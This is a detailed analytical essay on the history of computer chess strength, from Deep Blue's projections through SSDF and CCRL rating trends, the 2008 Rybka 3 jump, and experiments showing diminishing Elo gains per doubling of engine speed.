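The two forecasts contradict each other less than their numbers alone would suggest, because each was conditional. Berliner's group ruled out success only for a machine with no more chess knowledge than existing ones. Hsu's group expected speed alone to produce "a serious challenge" to the champion, but counted on a long list of other improvements to win. They also admitted that Deep Thought's evaluation function was probably worse than those of the best commercial machines. The two groups disagreed about how far speed alone could take a machine.

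Kasparov conceded that a machine searching a billion positions a second might defeat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He expected the best players to prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses.

### Planning Deep Blue, and what it reached

The successor became Deep Blue. In *Deep Blue System Overview*, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) calculated more carefully the speed it needed. Their rule was that each extra ply added about 200 rating points and required a sixfold increase in speed. That comes to 77 points per doubling of speed, or roughly 260 for a tenfold increase. They also described Belle's gain as "close to 100 rating points" per doubling, which is somewhat more than the 77 their rule implies.

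The calculation starts from Deep Thought's loss to Kasparov in an exhibition match in October 1989:

1. Deep Thought's rating was about 350 points below Kasparov's.
2. Kasparov had studied the machine's games beforehand, which might have been worth another 200 points, for a total gap of 550.
3. At 200 points per ply, closing the gap takes three more plies.
4. Three plies take 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the speed. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions a second, so its successor would need at least 150 million.

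The team knew that Belle's results had tapered off beyond eight plies, which cast doubt on the third step. They argued that the decline had not appeared when faster machines were built. Deep Thought, and to a lesser degree Hitech, played well above what Belle's curve predicted for their speed. But those machines also had newer programs, which the team suggested might have been better suited to deep search, through more selective searching or different chess knowledge. The machines' results show that a deep-searching machine could be strong, but not how much of its strength came from the depth.

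An older case has less of this problem. According to the same paper, the program Chess 4.5 played more than one full class (200 points) better on a supercomputer ten times as fast as its regular machine. But this was in the 1970s, at the level of a strong amateur.

Deep Blue lost its 1996 match against Kasparov by two points and won the 1997 rematch by one, which suggests that Deep Blue and Kasparov were about equal. The 1997 machine had 480 chess chips with a theoretical peak of about a billion positions a second, but Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, puts the sustained speed at 200 million.

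| | Projection of 1990 | Calculation of 1995 | Deep Blue in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions a second | 1 billion | at least 150 million | 200 million |
| Ordinary search depth | 14–15 plies | 3 more than Deep Thought | about 12 plies |
| Strength relative to Kasparov | 500 points above | equal | about equal |

The projection of 3400 was much too high. Part of the shortfall came from speed, since the finished machine ran at a fifth of the planned rate, but that should have reduced its search depth by less than one ply and its rating by about 180 points. The 1990 rule would still have put Deep Blue at about 3200. Regan estimates from the quality of its moves that it played the 1997 match at 2850, plus or minus 190. Moravec's chart puts it at 2700 to 2750, by Regan's reading, well below the straight line through the earlier machines.

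The 1995 calculation used the same 200 points per ply and was almost exactly right because it allowed for Kasparov's preparation. Without that allowance, the gap would have been 350 points, and a machine searching 200 million positions a second should have been nearly 300 points stronger than Kasparov.

Deep Blue's results can be used to estimate how much speed raised a program's rating. Deep Blue was about 290 times as fast as Deep Thought, or 8.2 doublings. If it gained 350 points, the gain was 43 per doubling. If the 200 points for preparation were real and it gained 550, the gain was 67 per doubling. Both figures are upper limits for speed because they include the effects of everything else that had changed since 1989, though the small number of games leaves a wide margin of error on each.

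After the 1996 loss, in which Kasparov found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two games easily, Hsu judged that speed alone had apparently not been enough. The team redesigned the chip to hold as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible and made speed the second priority. More work on the software could have made the system two to four times as fast, but they worked on chess knowledge instead. In slides titled *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu called speed apparently necessary but doubted that it was sufficient.

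That is close to what Berliner had argued. Regan places Deep Blue between the two 1990 projections, which is fair when only its rating is considered. But Berliner's forecast was for a machine that gained search depth and no knowledge, and nobody built such a machine to play Kasparov.

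## 1997 to 2013: passing the world champion, and the jump that followed

People usually date computers passing the human world champion to 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by one point in a six-game match. Under the rating formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points, but the margin of error for six games is several times as large. AI Impacts notes that the win does not imply that Deep Blue had the higher rating. Other machines and other measures give later dates.

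### When machines passed the best human

After IBM retired Deep Blue, programs for ordinary computers took over the matches against top players. Regan lists their results. In 2000 Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 in a grandmaster tournament at Dortmund. In 2002 Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title. In 2003 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with another version of Fritz. In these four events, the programs scored half the points, 13½ out of 27.

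Programs did better over the next three years. They scored 16½ out of 24 against grandmasters in Bilbao in 2004 and 2005, Hydra beat Michael Adams 5½–½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. Together they scored 26 out of 36, which corresponds to a lead of about 165 rating points. The two groups of games were played about three years apart on average, so the programs gained roughly 50 points a year on people. This is a weak check because the opponents differed and the margin of error on the gain is about 180 points either way, but it is one of the few estimates of the slope in this period that doesn't depend on games between programs.

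The top program on the SSDF list was rated 2808 at the end of 2005 and 2902 at the end of 2006. AI Impacts compares these ratings with Kasparov's record of 2851 and concludes that programs passed it in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 took the lead on the list. Using Carlsen's later record of 2882 gives the same year.

The date when computers passed the best human depends on the level of the rating list and on which human is used for comparison. Without SSDF's 100-point cut in 2000, Deep Fritz 7.0 would have been rated 2859 at the end of 2002, already above Kasparov's record. The best active players were also below that record for much of the decade. Veselin Topalov led the January 2009 list with 2796 (FIDE, 2008), which the SSDF leader had passed by the end of 2004.

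The delay between Deep Blue beating Kasparov in 1997 and the top program on the SSDF list passing his peak rating is about what the trend predicts. In 1997 the best home-computer program was rated 2418, about 430 points below that peak. At 50 points a year, closing the gap takes between eight and nine years.

Smaller machines took longer still. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, a program for handheld devices, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament that Regan lists as Mercosur. The field was much weaker than those at Dortmund or Bilbao, but Regan estimates Pocket Fritz's rating from the quality of its moves at 2905, plus or minus 165.

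| Machine | Evidence that it matched or passed the best human | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Won a match against Kasparov | 1997 |
| Programs on match computers | Drew with Kramnik and Kasparov | 2002–2003 |
| Home computer with one processor | SSDF rating above Kasparov's record | 2006 |
| Handheld device | Quality of moves in one tournament | about 2009 |

The dates span twelve years, and each is reasonable for the machine it describes. The SSDF date is the most useful for the long-run trend, because the slope also comes from the SSDF list.

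AI Impacts estimated how long computers spent within the human range. A 1957 program played at a rating of about 800, the level of a beginner, and Rybka passed the best human 49 years later. The top program's rating had risen for another 14 years by July 2020, and AI Impacts knew of no particular upper limit.

### The slope before and after

If reaching human level slowed progress or sped it up, the slope of the ratings should change there. The table gives the slopes of straight lines fitted to the top SSDF rating at the end of each year, over the ten years before and the ten years after each of the two main crossing dates. The margins are 95% intervals, calculated from the scatter of the ratings around each line.

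| Crossing date | Ten years before, points a year | Ten years after, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 (Deep Blue) | 46 ± 5 | 50 ± 9 |
| 2006 (Rybka 1.2) | 54 ± 9 | 37 ± 19 |

Neither difference in the yearly rise is larger than its margin of error. Around 1997 the difference is 4 points a year, with a margin of about 10. Around 2006 it is 17 points a year in the other direction, with a margin of about 19. The true margins are wider, because the calculation treats each year's deviation from the line as independent, when high years tend to follow high years and low years tend to follow low ones. This happens because the top-rated engine or its test machine often stays the same from one year to the next.

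The second comparison is less reassuring than the first, because a slowdown from 54 to 37 points a year would be large and the data only just fail to establish it. But hardly any year between 2006 and 2016 followed the fitted line. The leader's rating rose by 303 points in 2008, stayed almost level for four years, then climbed again. From 2006 to 2016 it gained 464 points, or 46 a year.

The slope could have changed modestly at human level without showing in these numbers, but a doubling or halving at the time of Deep Blue would have been visible.

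### How a steady rise produces a sudden defeat

Although computer chess ratings rise steadily, a champion who plays computers every year sees little change in the results until the program is close to the champion's own strength.

A program that starts 2,000 points below the champion and gains 50 points a year is still 1,000 points behind after twenty years. Despite this large gain, the champion would still win every game in a match of realistic length.

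Most of the change in a program's results against a given opponent happens during a comparatively short part of the rise. An expected score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, corresponds to a rating lead of 400 × log10(9) ≈ 382 points. To go from an expected score of 10% to 90%, a program has to move from 382 points below its opponent to 382 points above, a gain of about 763 points. That takes a little over 15 years at 50 points a year, or 19 years at 40. Going from 25% to 75% takes half as long.

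The change took fifteen years, but it seems sudden partly because famous matches were rare. Someone who followed only world champions' matches against computers saw Kasparov win easily in 1989, win again in 1996 and lose in 1997.

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers hired at the AI company Anthropic, describes a faster transition in *Horses*, an essay posted in December 2025. Jones writes that computer chess improved by 50 points a year for 40 years, and that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 but lose 90% ten years later. Jones concludes, "Progress in chess was steady. Equivalence to humans was sudden." The essay draws the same lesson from horses, most of which disappeared from the United States between 1930 and 1950, after engines had improved gradually for two centuries. It also draws the lesson from Jones's own job of answering new colleagues'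 questions, most of which an AI system took over within six months.

In the chess example, a gain of 50 rating points a year is too slow to take the computer from winning 10% of games to winning 90% in ten years. It adds up to 500 points, which would raise the computer's expected score from 19% to 81% if it started 250 points below its opponent and finished 250 above. Raising the expected score from 10% to 90% would require 76 points a year. If the percentages count only wins, the required rate is higher still, because some games are drawn and a player who wins 90% of games scores more than 90% of the points.

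The actual ratings don't support the claim either. The SSDF leader rose from 2607 at the end of 2000 to 3227 at the end of 2010. That gain of 620 points is faster than the long-run trend but 143 points short of what the claim requires, so no rating for the grandmaster would make both halves of the claim true. The next table shows when the leader should have reached each stage against two opponents of fixed strength.

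| Opponent | Opponent scores 90% | Equal | Opponent scores 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster rated 2500 | 1990 | 1999 | 2006 |
| Kasparov at his peak, 2851 | about 1999 | 2006 | 2008 |

The change took about 16 years for an ordinary grandmaster and was well under way by 2000. It took about ten years for a player of Kasparov's strength, as Jones says, but only because that period ends with the 2008 jump.

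The match results count more directly against the first half of the claim. Programs scored 13½ points in their 27 games against top players between 2000 and 2003, but would have scored only about 2.7 if the top players had scored 90%. The second half of the claim is better supported. By 2010 the best program's rating implied an expected score of under 2% for a grandmaster rated 2500 and about 10% for Kasparov at his peak. Jones's general point, that steady progress can overtake a fixed competitor within a small part of the whole record, still holds, but the period was closer to fifteen years than ten, and for most grandmasters it began around 1990.

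### Ratings from the quality of moves

The dates above depend on comparing ratings from two separate pools of players. Regan avoids this comparison by rating players from their moves, which puts a person and a program on one scale even if they never played each other.

Regan's method uses the chess engine Rybka 3 to analyse almost every legal move in a position to a reported depth of 13. Regan trained a statistical model on thousands of games by people rated between 1600 and 2700 to estimate how often players at each level choose moves that are inferior by Rybka's evaluation. The model then estimates a rating from a new set of moves. It excludes the first eight moves of a game, repeated positions, and positions where one side is ahead by more than three pawns.

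The margins in this selection are two standard errors, which is about a 95% interval.

| Year | Engine | Opponent or event | Score | Rating from moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | David Levy | 1½/6 | 2120 ± 490 |
| 1983 | Belle | U.S. Open | 5½/10 | 2180 ± 300 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | Long Beach | 5½/7 | 2780 ± 230 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 3½/6 | 2850 ± 190 |
| 2000 | Deep Junior | Dortmund | 4½/9 | 2845 ± 165 |
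| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4/8 | 3055 ± 140 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5½/6 | 3160 ± 115 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4/6 | 2985 ± 160 |
| 2011 | Junior | World computer championship | 6/8 | 3065 ± 120 |
| 2013 | Junior | World computer championship | 7½/10 | 2995 ± 120 |
| 2015 | Jonny | World computer championship | 7/8 | 2970 ± 110 |

Single entries are too uncertain to show much, so averages are a steadier guide. Deep Thought's eight events from 1988 to 1991 average about 2605. The six events from 1993 to 1997 that Regan lists under Deep Blue average about 2845. Thirteen events from 2000 to 2006 average about 2965, and the three championships from 2011 to 2015 average 3010. The average therefore rose by about 240, 120 and then 45 points from one group to the next.

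Taken at face value, these figures show the rating curve flattening soon after machines passed the world champion, and Regan concludes that rating gains flatten over time. But the figures contradict the SSDF list, where the top rating rose 526 points between the end of 2005 and the end of 2015.

The move-quality figures near the top of their range are doubtful. The training games stop at 2700, so every higher value is an extrapolation. The method also treats Rybka 3's choices at depth 13 as correct, though they can be wrong. If an engine finds a better move, the method counts that move as a mistake, and a perfect player would lose credit this way quite often. Regan acknowledges that the method "is really measuring similarity to RYBKA 3" and that it probably loses resolution before 3100.

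Results between strong engines confirm that large differences remained above this level. *SSDF Rating List 2010-09-09* (Karlsson, 2010) reports that Hiarcs 13.1, on SSDF's newer machine, beat Junior 10.1, on the older one, by 43 points to 5. That score implies a gap of about 370 rating points, even though Junior was itself rated 2857. A scale that puts nearly all strong engines between 2850 and 3150 can hardly represent differences this large.

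The choice of events adds to the flattening. Deep Thought and Deep Blue were the strongest machines of their day, but later winners of the world computer championship were not necessarily the strongest programs. Deep Junior won in 2011, but an older version, Deep Junior 10.1, running on a slower computer, was only 17th on Karlsson's list, 238 points behind the leader. Regan's method rates the 2013 winner 100 points below the average of the four programs that finished behind it.

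Ratings from this method also depend more on a player's accuracy than on the difficulty of the problems they set for their opponent. Kasparov won the 1996 match against Deep Blue 4–2, but the quality of his moves corresponded to a rating of 2610, about 300 points below the machine's, though the error margins overlap. A person who steers a game into positions that computers misjudge may win without playing moves that a computer would rate highly.

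Regan's figures are good evidence that computers reached the world champion's level sometime between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, but they are poor evidence about what happened afterwards.

### The jump of 2008

Grace finds two large jumps at the top of the CCRL rating list, in 2006 and 2008. Both came with new versions of Rybka, a program written by Vasik Rajlich. The list's leading program changed twelve other times, but those changes are much harder to see in the ratings.

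The first jump was modest on the SSDF list. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 was rated 94 points above the previous year's leader on the same computer. The leaders of the preceding two years had gained only 17 points in total, so Rybka mostly brought the list back to its trend. An earlier version was also strong on old hardware. On Karlsson's list, Rybka 1.0 beta is rated 2770 on a 450 MHz machine of the type SSDF used in 1999 and 2000. The best program on that type of machine at the end of 2000 was rated 2607.

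The second jump was much larger. At the end of 2007 the leader was Rybka 2.3.1 at 2935. A year later it was Deep Rybka 3 at 3238, where "Deep" marks a version that can use several processors. But SSDF had also changed its test computers, from a single 1.2 GHz Athlon processor to four cores at 2.4 GHz with a 64-bit operating system.

SSDF then tested the new program on the old machine as well, which makes it possible to take the jump apart. ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* gives the three ratings:

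- Rybka 2.3.1 on the old machine: 2925
- Deep Rybka 3 on the old machine: 3066
- Deep Rybka 3 on the new machine: 3227

About half of the jump came from the better program and about half from the better computer. The program added 141 points and the computer 161, but this division was approximate because the rating used to separate the two effects came from only 190 games and had a margin of about 50 points. By September 2010, with 332 games, the program's share on Karlsson's list was 164 points and the computer's was 129.

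Lists that had not changed their hardware, such as CCRL's, confirm that Rybka 3 was a large advance. In *CCRL update (20th June 2008)*, before the release, Rybka 2.3.2a led Zappa Mexico II by about 55 points on four processors. In *CCRL update (15th May 2009)* (Banks, 2009), Rybka 3 led the same version of Zappa by 162 points, 107 more than its predecessor had. That list also includes an older free version, Rybka 2.2n2, for direct comparison. The volunteer list *CEGT* (2009) includes both Rybka 3 and its predecessor on four processors.

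| List | Earlier version | Processors | Advantage of Rybka 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF, from ChessBase | 2.3.1 | 1 | 141 |
| SSDF, from Karlsson | 2.3.1 | 1 | 164 |
| CCRL, from Banks | 2.2n2 | 1 | 162 |
| CCRL, from Banks | 2.2n2 | 4 | 122 |
| *CEGT* | 2.3.2a | 4 | 116 |

The estimates range from 116 to 164 points, or two to three years of ordinary progress in a single release. Better opening preparation can't be the main reason, because CCRL gives both sides the same general openings. Banks (2008), in *CCRL rating lists updated (8th August 2008)*, also reported that Rybka 3 led its closest rivals by 200 points in a variant with shuffled starting positions, where an opening library is useless.

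The new computer helped every program. Grace cites an average gain of 120 points across the list. Karlsson's list of September 2010 includes ratings for the same versions of seven programs on both machines. They gained from 118 points (Junior 10.1) to 171 points (Fritz 12), with an average of 142.

Grace tries to divide the 120 points further, using CCRL's comparisons between versions of Rybka. Doubling the number of processors added 30 to 60 points, and moving to a 64-bit system added about 30. That leaves 0 to 30 points for the doubled clock speed, well short of the 60 that chess programmers usually assume. If the total were 142 instead, up to about 50 points would be left, so the shortfall may come from using the average rather than from the processor. Clock speed is also a poor measure of how much faster the new chip was, because chips of different designs do different amounts of work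 per cycle.

This part of the jump reflects when the testers upgraded their hardware. Until 2001, SSDF's leading entry rarely ran on the same type of machine for more than two years in a row. It then ran on the 1.2 GHz Athlon for seven years, while the computers in shops became much faster. ChessBase notes that critics had complained about substandard machines before SSDF replaced them. Because of the delay, seven years of hardware progress affected the ratings all at once.

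### Measuring the jump in years

The importance of a 303-point jump depends on how fast ratings were already rising. AI Impacts compared jumps across very different technologies by expressing each one as the number of years of earlier progress it delivered at once. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers collected around ninety suggestions of possible breaks in progress and eventually examined 37 trends.

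For chess the calculation runs as follows:

1. Fit a straight line to the SSDF leaders from 1985 to 2007. It rises by 52 points a year.
2. Extend the line to the end of 2008. It predicts a rating of about 3015.
3. Subtract this from the actual rating: 3238 − 3015 = 223 points.
4. Divide by the yearly rise: 223 / 52 ≈ 4.3 years.

The jump is also 4.3 years when measured from the 2007 rating against a trend line drawn from the first entry in 1984 to the last entry before the jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports a four-year discontinuity in 2008 and none of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

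The investigation looked for breaks equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. In chess, a break that large would have required a rating of about 3535 at the end of 2008, a level the SSDF leader did not reach until 2020. The wider study found such breaks in some other technologies, including ten events that each contributed more than a century of progress.

The figure of four years depends on the slope of the underlying trend, but it stays below ten for any reasonable slope. The jump from 2935 to 3238 would count as 6.6 years at 40 points a year and four years at 60.

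The four-year figure also includes the effect of the change of computers. If SSDF had introduced faster machines gradually, so that the 142 points arrived evenly over the seven years to 2008, the leader's rating at the end of 2007 would have been about 120 points higher, and the rise during 2008 would have been about 180 points instead of 303. That is about 125 points more than in a normal year, an excess equal to a little over two years of progress. Following Grace, AI Impacts attributes the jump partly to hardware and partly to software, but it does not correct the four-year figure for the hardware.

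### The standstill to 2012

After the jump, progress on the SSDF list almost stopped. The leader's year-end ratings from 2008 to 2012 were 3238, 3232, 3227, 3216 and 3221. Deep Rybka 3 led for the first three years and Deep Rybka 4 for the next two. Komodo 5.1 took over in 2013 at 3241, three points above the 2008 leader.

Grace remarks that a falling record maklittle sense as a measure of the best available program, since the older programs still exist. The record probably falls because a new leader has often had some luck, which affects its rating less as it plays more games. Deep Rybka 3's rating fell from 3238 to 3213 by September 2010, when it had played 1,085 games.

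The ratings did not rise partly because SSDF again kept the same test machine, this time from 2008 to 2016, so the list gained nothing further from hardware. SSDF's choice of programs may also have contributed. Houdini, which Grace names as the top-rated program of 2013, never appears among SSDF's year-end leaders. On the CCRL list, Grace found that the best engine of 2013 was 256 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best of 2006, with the same number of processors. Rybka 4.1, a later release than the version that led SSDF in 2011, was 204 points stronger than Rybka 1.1. The best engine of 2013 was therefore about 50 points stronger than Rybka 4.1, a gain that SSDF's figures do not show.

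The volunteer lists are hard to interpret in these years. On CEGT, all the leading engines fell by about 200 points at once in 2012, which must reflect a new method of calculation. Banks told Grace that a similar change probably caused the late jumps on the CCRL list. Progress between 2008 and 2013 was slow on every list Grace examined, but the rate is uncertain.

Grace found no burst of progress in the ratings by 2013 from open-source engines and internet forums, though many people in the field had expected one. Robert Houdart, Houdini's author, said these resources had made it far easier to write a strong program than twenty years before.

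Over a longer period, the jump and the standstill nearly cancel out. A line fitted to the leaders' ratings from 1985 to 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, reaches about 2955 in 2008, when the leader was more than 280 points higher. It reaches about 3200 in 2013, when the leader was only 41 points higher. The close match in 2013 is partly luck, since it depends on when SSDF replaced its machines and which programs it tested.

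### Whether human level had anything to do with it

On the SSDF list, Rybka passed Kasparov's record rating in 2006, and the largest jump in the list's history came two years later. The timing might suggest that programs improved faster once they had nothing left to learn from people.

Half of the jump came solely from faster test machines, which SSDF bought after critics objected to the slow ones. Every program gained from the change. If SSDF had bought the machines in 2004, that half of the jump would have appeared then.

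Rybka 3 accounts for the other half, and other programs did not repeat its leap when they passed the same level. Karlsson's list includes several families of programs on the old machine, where the hardware is constant. Fritz went from 2846 in version 10 to 2912 in version 11 and 2939 in version 12. Shredder 9 led the list at 2808 in 2005, and versions 11 and 12 reached 2899 and 2980. These steps took both programs past the human record but were ordinary in size, so if reaching human level opened up a new source of progress, it did so only for Rybka.

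There is also no obvious mechanism by which passing the world champion would have changed the rate of improvement. The programs of this period searched millions of positions and scored them with formulas whose weights, Regan notes, increasingly came from massive empirical testing. Programmers wanted versions that won more games against other engines, and the strength of the best human did not affect those results. Customers also still wanted stronger programs after 2006, though for a different purpose. ChessBase, which sold Rybka 3, described interactive analysis as the main use of chess software.

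The pause just before programs passed the best human players is a better argument for a human-level effect, but ratings also paused at levels with no special meaning for humans. The top programs at the end of 2003, 2004 and 2005 were rated 2791, 2800 and 2808, almost exactly level with the best active players. At the normal rate, the top rating would have risen by about 100 points in those two years. Similar pauses occurred in 1985 and 1986, when the same machine led at 1827, and in 1990 and 1991 at around 2130. A longer one followed after 2008 at about 3230. Rybka 1.2 ended the pause near 2800 on the same old processor, so neither the hardware nor the game itself was keeping programs at that level.

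The alignment of the lists with human ratings is too uncertain to support many further conclusions. A 100-point error in SSDF's level would move the crossing to 2002 or 2008, depending on its direction. If Tomic was right that the list rated its top programs too high, the later date is more plausible, and the crossing falls inside the jump. Even that would be weak evidence of a connection between the two, because a 300-point jump, whatever its cause, has a fair chance of taking programs past any given rating nearby.

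## 1997 to 2021: one program run at many speeds

Testing the logarithmic law requires running one unchanged program at different speeds, because programs and machines change together in rating lists. Belle's matches had been too short to give a conclusive answer. From 1997, experimenters played far more games with much deeper searches, and nearly every program they tried gained less as it got faster.

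### How often a deeper search changes the move

In the first of these tests, which involved no games, Hyatt and Newborn (1997) had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies and counted how often an extra ply led it to choose a new move. If deep searches had little left to find, this rate should have fallen. According to Heinz, it stayed at 15% to 17% from the ninth ply to the fourteenth. Hyatt and Newborn concluded that they could expect programs to improve significantly by searching still deeper.

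Heinz (1999) got much the same result with a program called DarkThought, although its rate dipped to 13.7% at the fourteenth ply. But switching between equally good moves doesn't improve play, and only 30% to 50% of the new moves were ones the program had never preferred at a shallower depth. Otherwise it was returning to an earlier choice, which *Experimental Results* explains was typically because several good moves had nearly equal scores. The average was steady, but *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions* reports that in a subset of 130 positions, mostly endgames, the rate dropped markedly from the ninth ply in both programs.

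### Fritz against Fritz

Heinz then went back to self-play, using the commercial program Fritz 6. In each of seven matches, one copy searched a ply deeper than the other, from six plies against five up to twelve against eleven. The first results came from 14,650 games, with 1,050 to 3,000 per match. Heinz later brought every match up to 3,000 games, and Haworth reanalysed the full set in *Self-Play*.

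| Depths in plies | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 48% | 41% | 11% | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 42% | 48% | 10% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37% | 51% | 12% | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35% | 53% | 12% | 84 |

Even the smaller first set was enough for Heinz to state with 95% confidence that Fritz gained less at 9 to 12 plies than at 6 to 8, but not to show how fast the gain was falling. Haworth counted draws as draws, which narrows the margins of error, and found with more than 99.9% confidence that the score fell with every two plies of extra depth. Some single steps remain doubtful. The drop from 137 to 134 points could easily be due to chance, and the drop from 92 to 84 could be too, though less easily.

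This was the first solid evidence of diminishing returns in chess, but only per ply. Returns per doubling of speed could still be constant if each extra ply multiplied the work by a smaller factor as the search went deeper. If the sixth or seventh ply had multiplied Fritz's work by 4 and the twelfth only by 2, the gain per ply would have halved while the gain per doubling stayed the same. That would be a large change in the branching factor, but matches at fixed depth can't rule it out.

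Later tests found the same decline in other programs. Ajedrecista, in *Diminishing returns in fixed depth testing revisited*, ran 22,500 games with the engine Quazar at depths of 1 to 10 plies, and Adam Hair contributed 57,792 games by Houdini 2.0c at 2 to 17 plies. At greater depths both sets fit the same simple formula:

rating ≈ constant + 1,300 × ln(depth)

An extra ply then adds about 1,300 divided by the depth, or 130 points at ten plies and 65 at twenty. If depth grows with the logarithm of speed, the rating grows only with the logarithm of that logarithm, much more slowly than the law predicts. Ajedrecista left out the shallow depths, where the formula fits badly, and called this "maybe a little cheat."

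One reader suspected that the gains fell because of limited memory. An engine stores the positions it has already searched, and a deeper search fills that memory sooner. Both copies get the same amount, so the deeper one might play worse than it otherwise would. But Hair had already given the deeper versions of Houdini more memory, and their gains still fell.

### Houdini 3 and Stockfish 8

Limiting the number of nodes per move, instead of the depth, removes the conversion problem. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos had Houdini 3 play a copy of itself that could examine twice as many positions per move, starting at 2,000 nodes against 4,000 and doubling both limits twelve times. The last match took three days.

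Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, worked downwards from a known rating instead. CCRL rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 on an old Athlon processor with 15 minutes for 40 moves, enough to search about 17.5 million nodes per move. A computer ten times as fast can do the same search in 90 seconds for 40 moves. Hippke played Stockfish with 90 seconds against Stockfish with 45, and kept halving the time, twelve times in all. The first match had 100 games, and Hippke raised the number to 1,000 for the later half of the matches.

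| Nodes per move | Houdini 3: games (rounded) | Houdini 3: draws | Houdini 3: gain | Stockfish 8: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 5,000 | 16% | 303 | – |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 5,000 | 18% | 280 | 335 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 5,000 | 23% | 237 | 201 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 5,000 | 27% | 208 | 277 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 5,000 | 33% | 179 | 86 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 5,000 | 38% | 156 | 175 |
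| 128,000 to 256,000 | 2,000 | 43% | 136 | 53 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 2,000 | 47% | 134 | 67 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 2,000 | 51% | 115 | 108 |
| 1 to 2 million | 1,000 | 57% | 93 | 35 |
| 2 to 4 million | 1,000 | 61% | 79 | 28 |
| 4 to 8 million | 1,000 | 64% | 78 | 20 |
| 8 to 16 million | 1,000 | 67% | 68 | 14 |

The node counts for Stockfish are about 7% higher than those shown.

Houdini's results are the better measurement. Their margins of error are roughly 8 to 14 points either way, so the difference between 79 and 78 is not meaningful, but the fall from 303 to 68 is far too large to be chance. The logarithmic law therefore does not hold for this program over the whole range. It is a tolerable approximation over a short stretch, since the last three doublings, which represent four to six years of hardware progress, gave 79, 78 and 68 points.

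Stockfish's gains vary much more, and the 14-point gain at the fastest step is weak evidence on its own. Even if 80 of the 100 games were draws, the margin of error would be about 30 points either way. The four fastest steps average 24 points per doubling, with a margin of error of perhaps 15, so the average is clearly below Houdini's 80.

Another measurement of Stockfish contradicts this low figure. *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish developers, includes a 1,000-game match in which one copy had a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move and the other had eight times as long. The copy with more time was 218 points stronger, or 73 per doubling. The match covers a range of roughly 1 or 2 million to 13 million nodes per move, where Hippke's three fastest steps total only 62 points. The developers started their games from a varied set of openings. Hippke's sample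 command specifies none, and strong engines probably draw more often when they always begin from the normal starting position. The Stockfish versions may also have differed. Hippke's ladder supports the general shape of the curve but probably exaggerates how flat the top is.

Komodo, another leading engine, fits the pattern too. In *Doubling of time control*, a forum thread, eight successive doublings of its time added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points. The slowest games allowed almost 43 minutes plus 25.6 seconds per move. In *Elo Increase per Doubling*, Don Dailey ran Komodo at eleven speeds, from 512 nodes per move to about 524,000, with every version playing every other. The first two doublings added 210 and 223 points and the last two 105 and 131. Forum members tried several formulas on these ratings, and all fit well, but one had no upper limit, one levelled off at about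 4,490 and one at 6,028. The measurements therefore establish that the gains shrink, but not whether the rating would eventually level off.

### Thirty-five points, or seventy, or a hundred and fifty

Chess programmers usually estimate that doubling a program's speed adds 35 to 70 Elo points. In *Elo versus speed*, Osterlund thought the range of 50 to 70 came from Levy and Newborn's 1991 book. Osterlund's own test of three engines, at 0.1 to 0.4 seconds per move, gave 106 to 182 points. Nerici (2003) discussed the low estimate, drawn from the Swedish rating list, in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*.

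These figures are mostly compatible, because the experimenters measured at different speeds. Kaufman, who worked on Komodo, told Osterlund that a 1% gain in speed was worth about two rating points in extremely fast games and about one at a more ordinary limit of five minutes plus three seconds per move. Since 1% is about a seventieth of a doubling, this comes to roughly 140 and 70 points per doubling. The Stockfish developers later measured 2.10 points per 1% in ten-second games and 1.43 in one-minute games, or about 146 and 100 per doubling. Laskos's fitted curve for Houdini 3 gives 70 points per doubling at CCRL's blitz limit and, by extrapolation, 55 at 40 moves in 40 minutes and 45 at 40 moves in two hours.

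A figure per doubling therefore means little without the speed at which it applies. By 2020, Laskos had stopped giving general figures because the result also depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating software treats draws.

### Why the gain shrinks

Extra speed helps only where the slower copy would have made a mistake, and a stronger player makes fewer mistakes. Hair tested this directly by having Houdini 2.0c choose moves in 2,000 quiet positions at each depth. The program changed its move in about 20% of positions when the depth rose from nine plies to ten, 13% from twelve to thirteen and 8% from nineteen to twenty. This differs from Crafty's steady 15% to 17%, perhaps because the program and the type of position were different. Guid and Bratko ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the decline depends on how favourable the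 position is and how good the program's evaluation function is.

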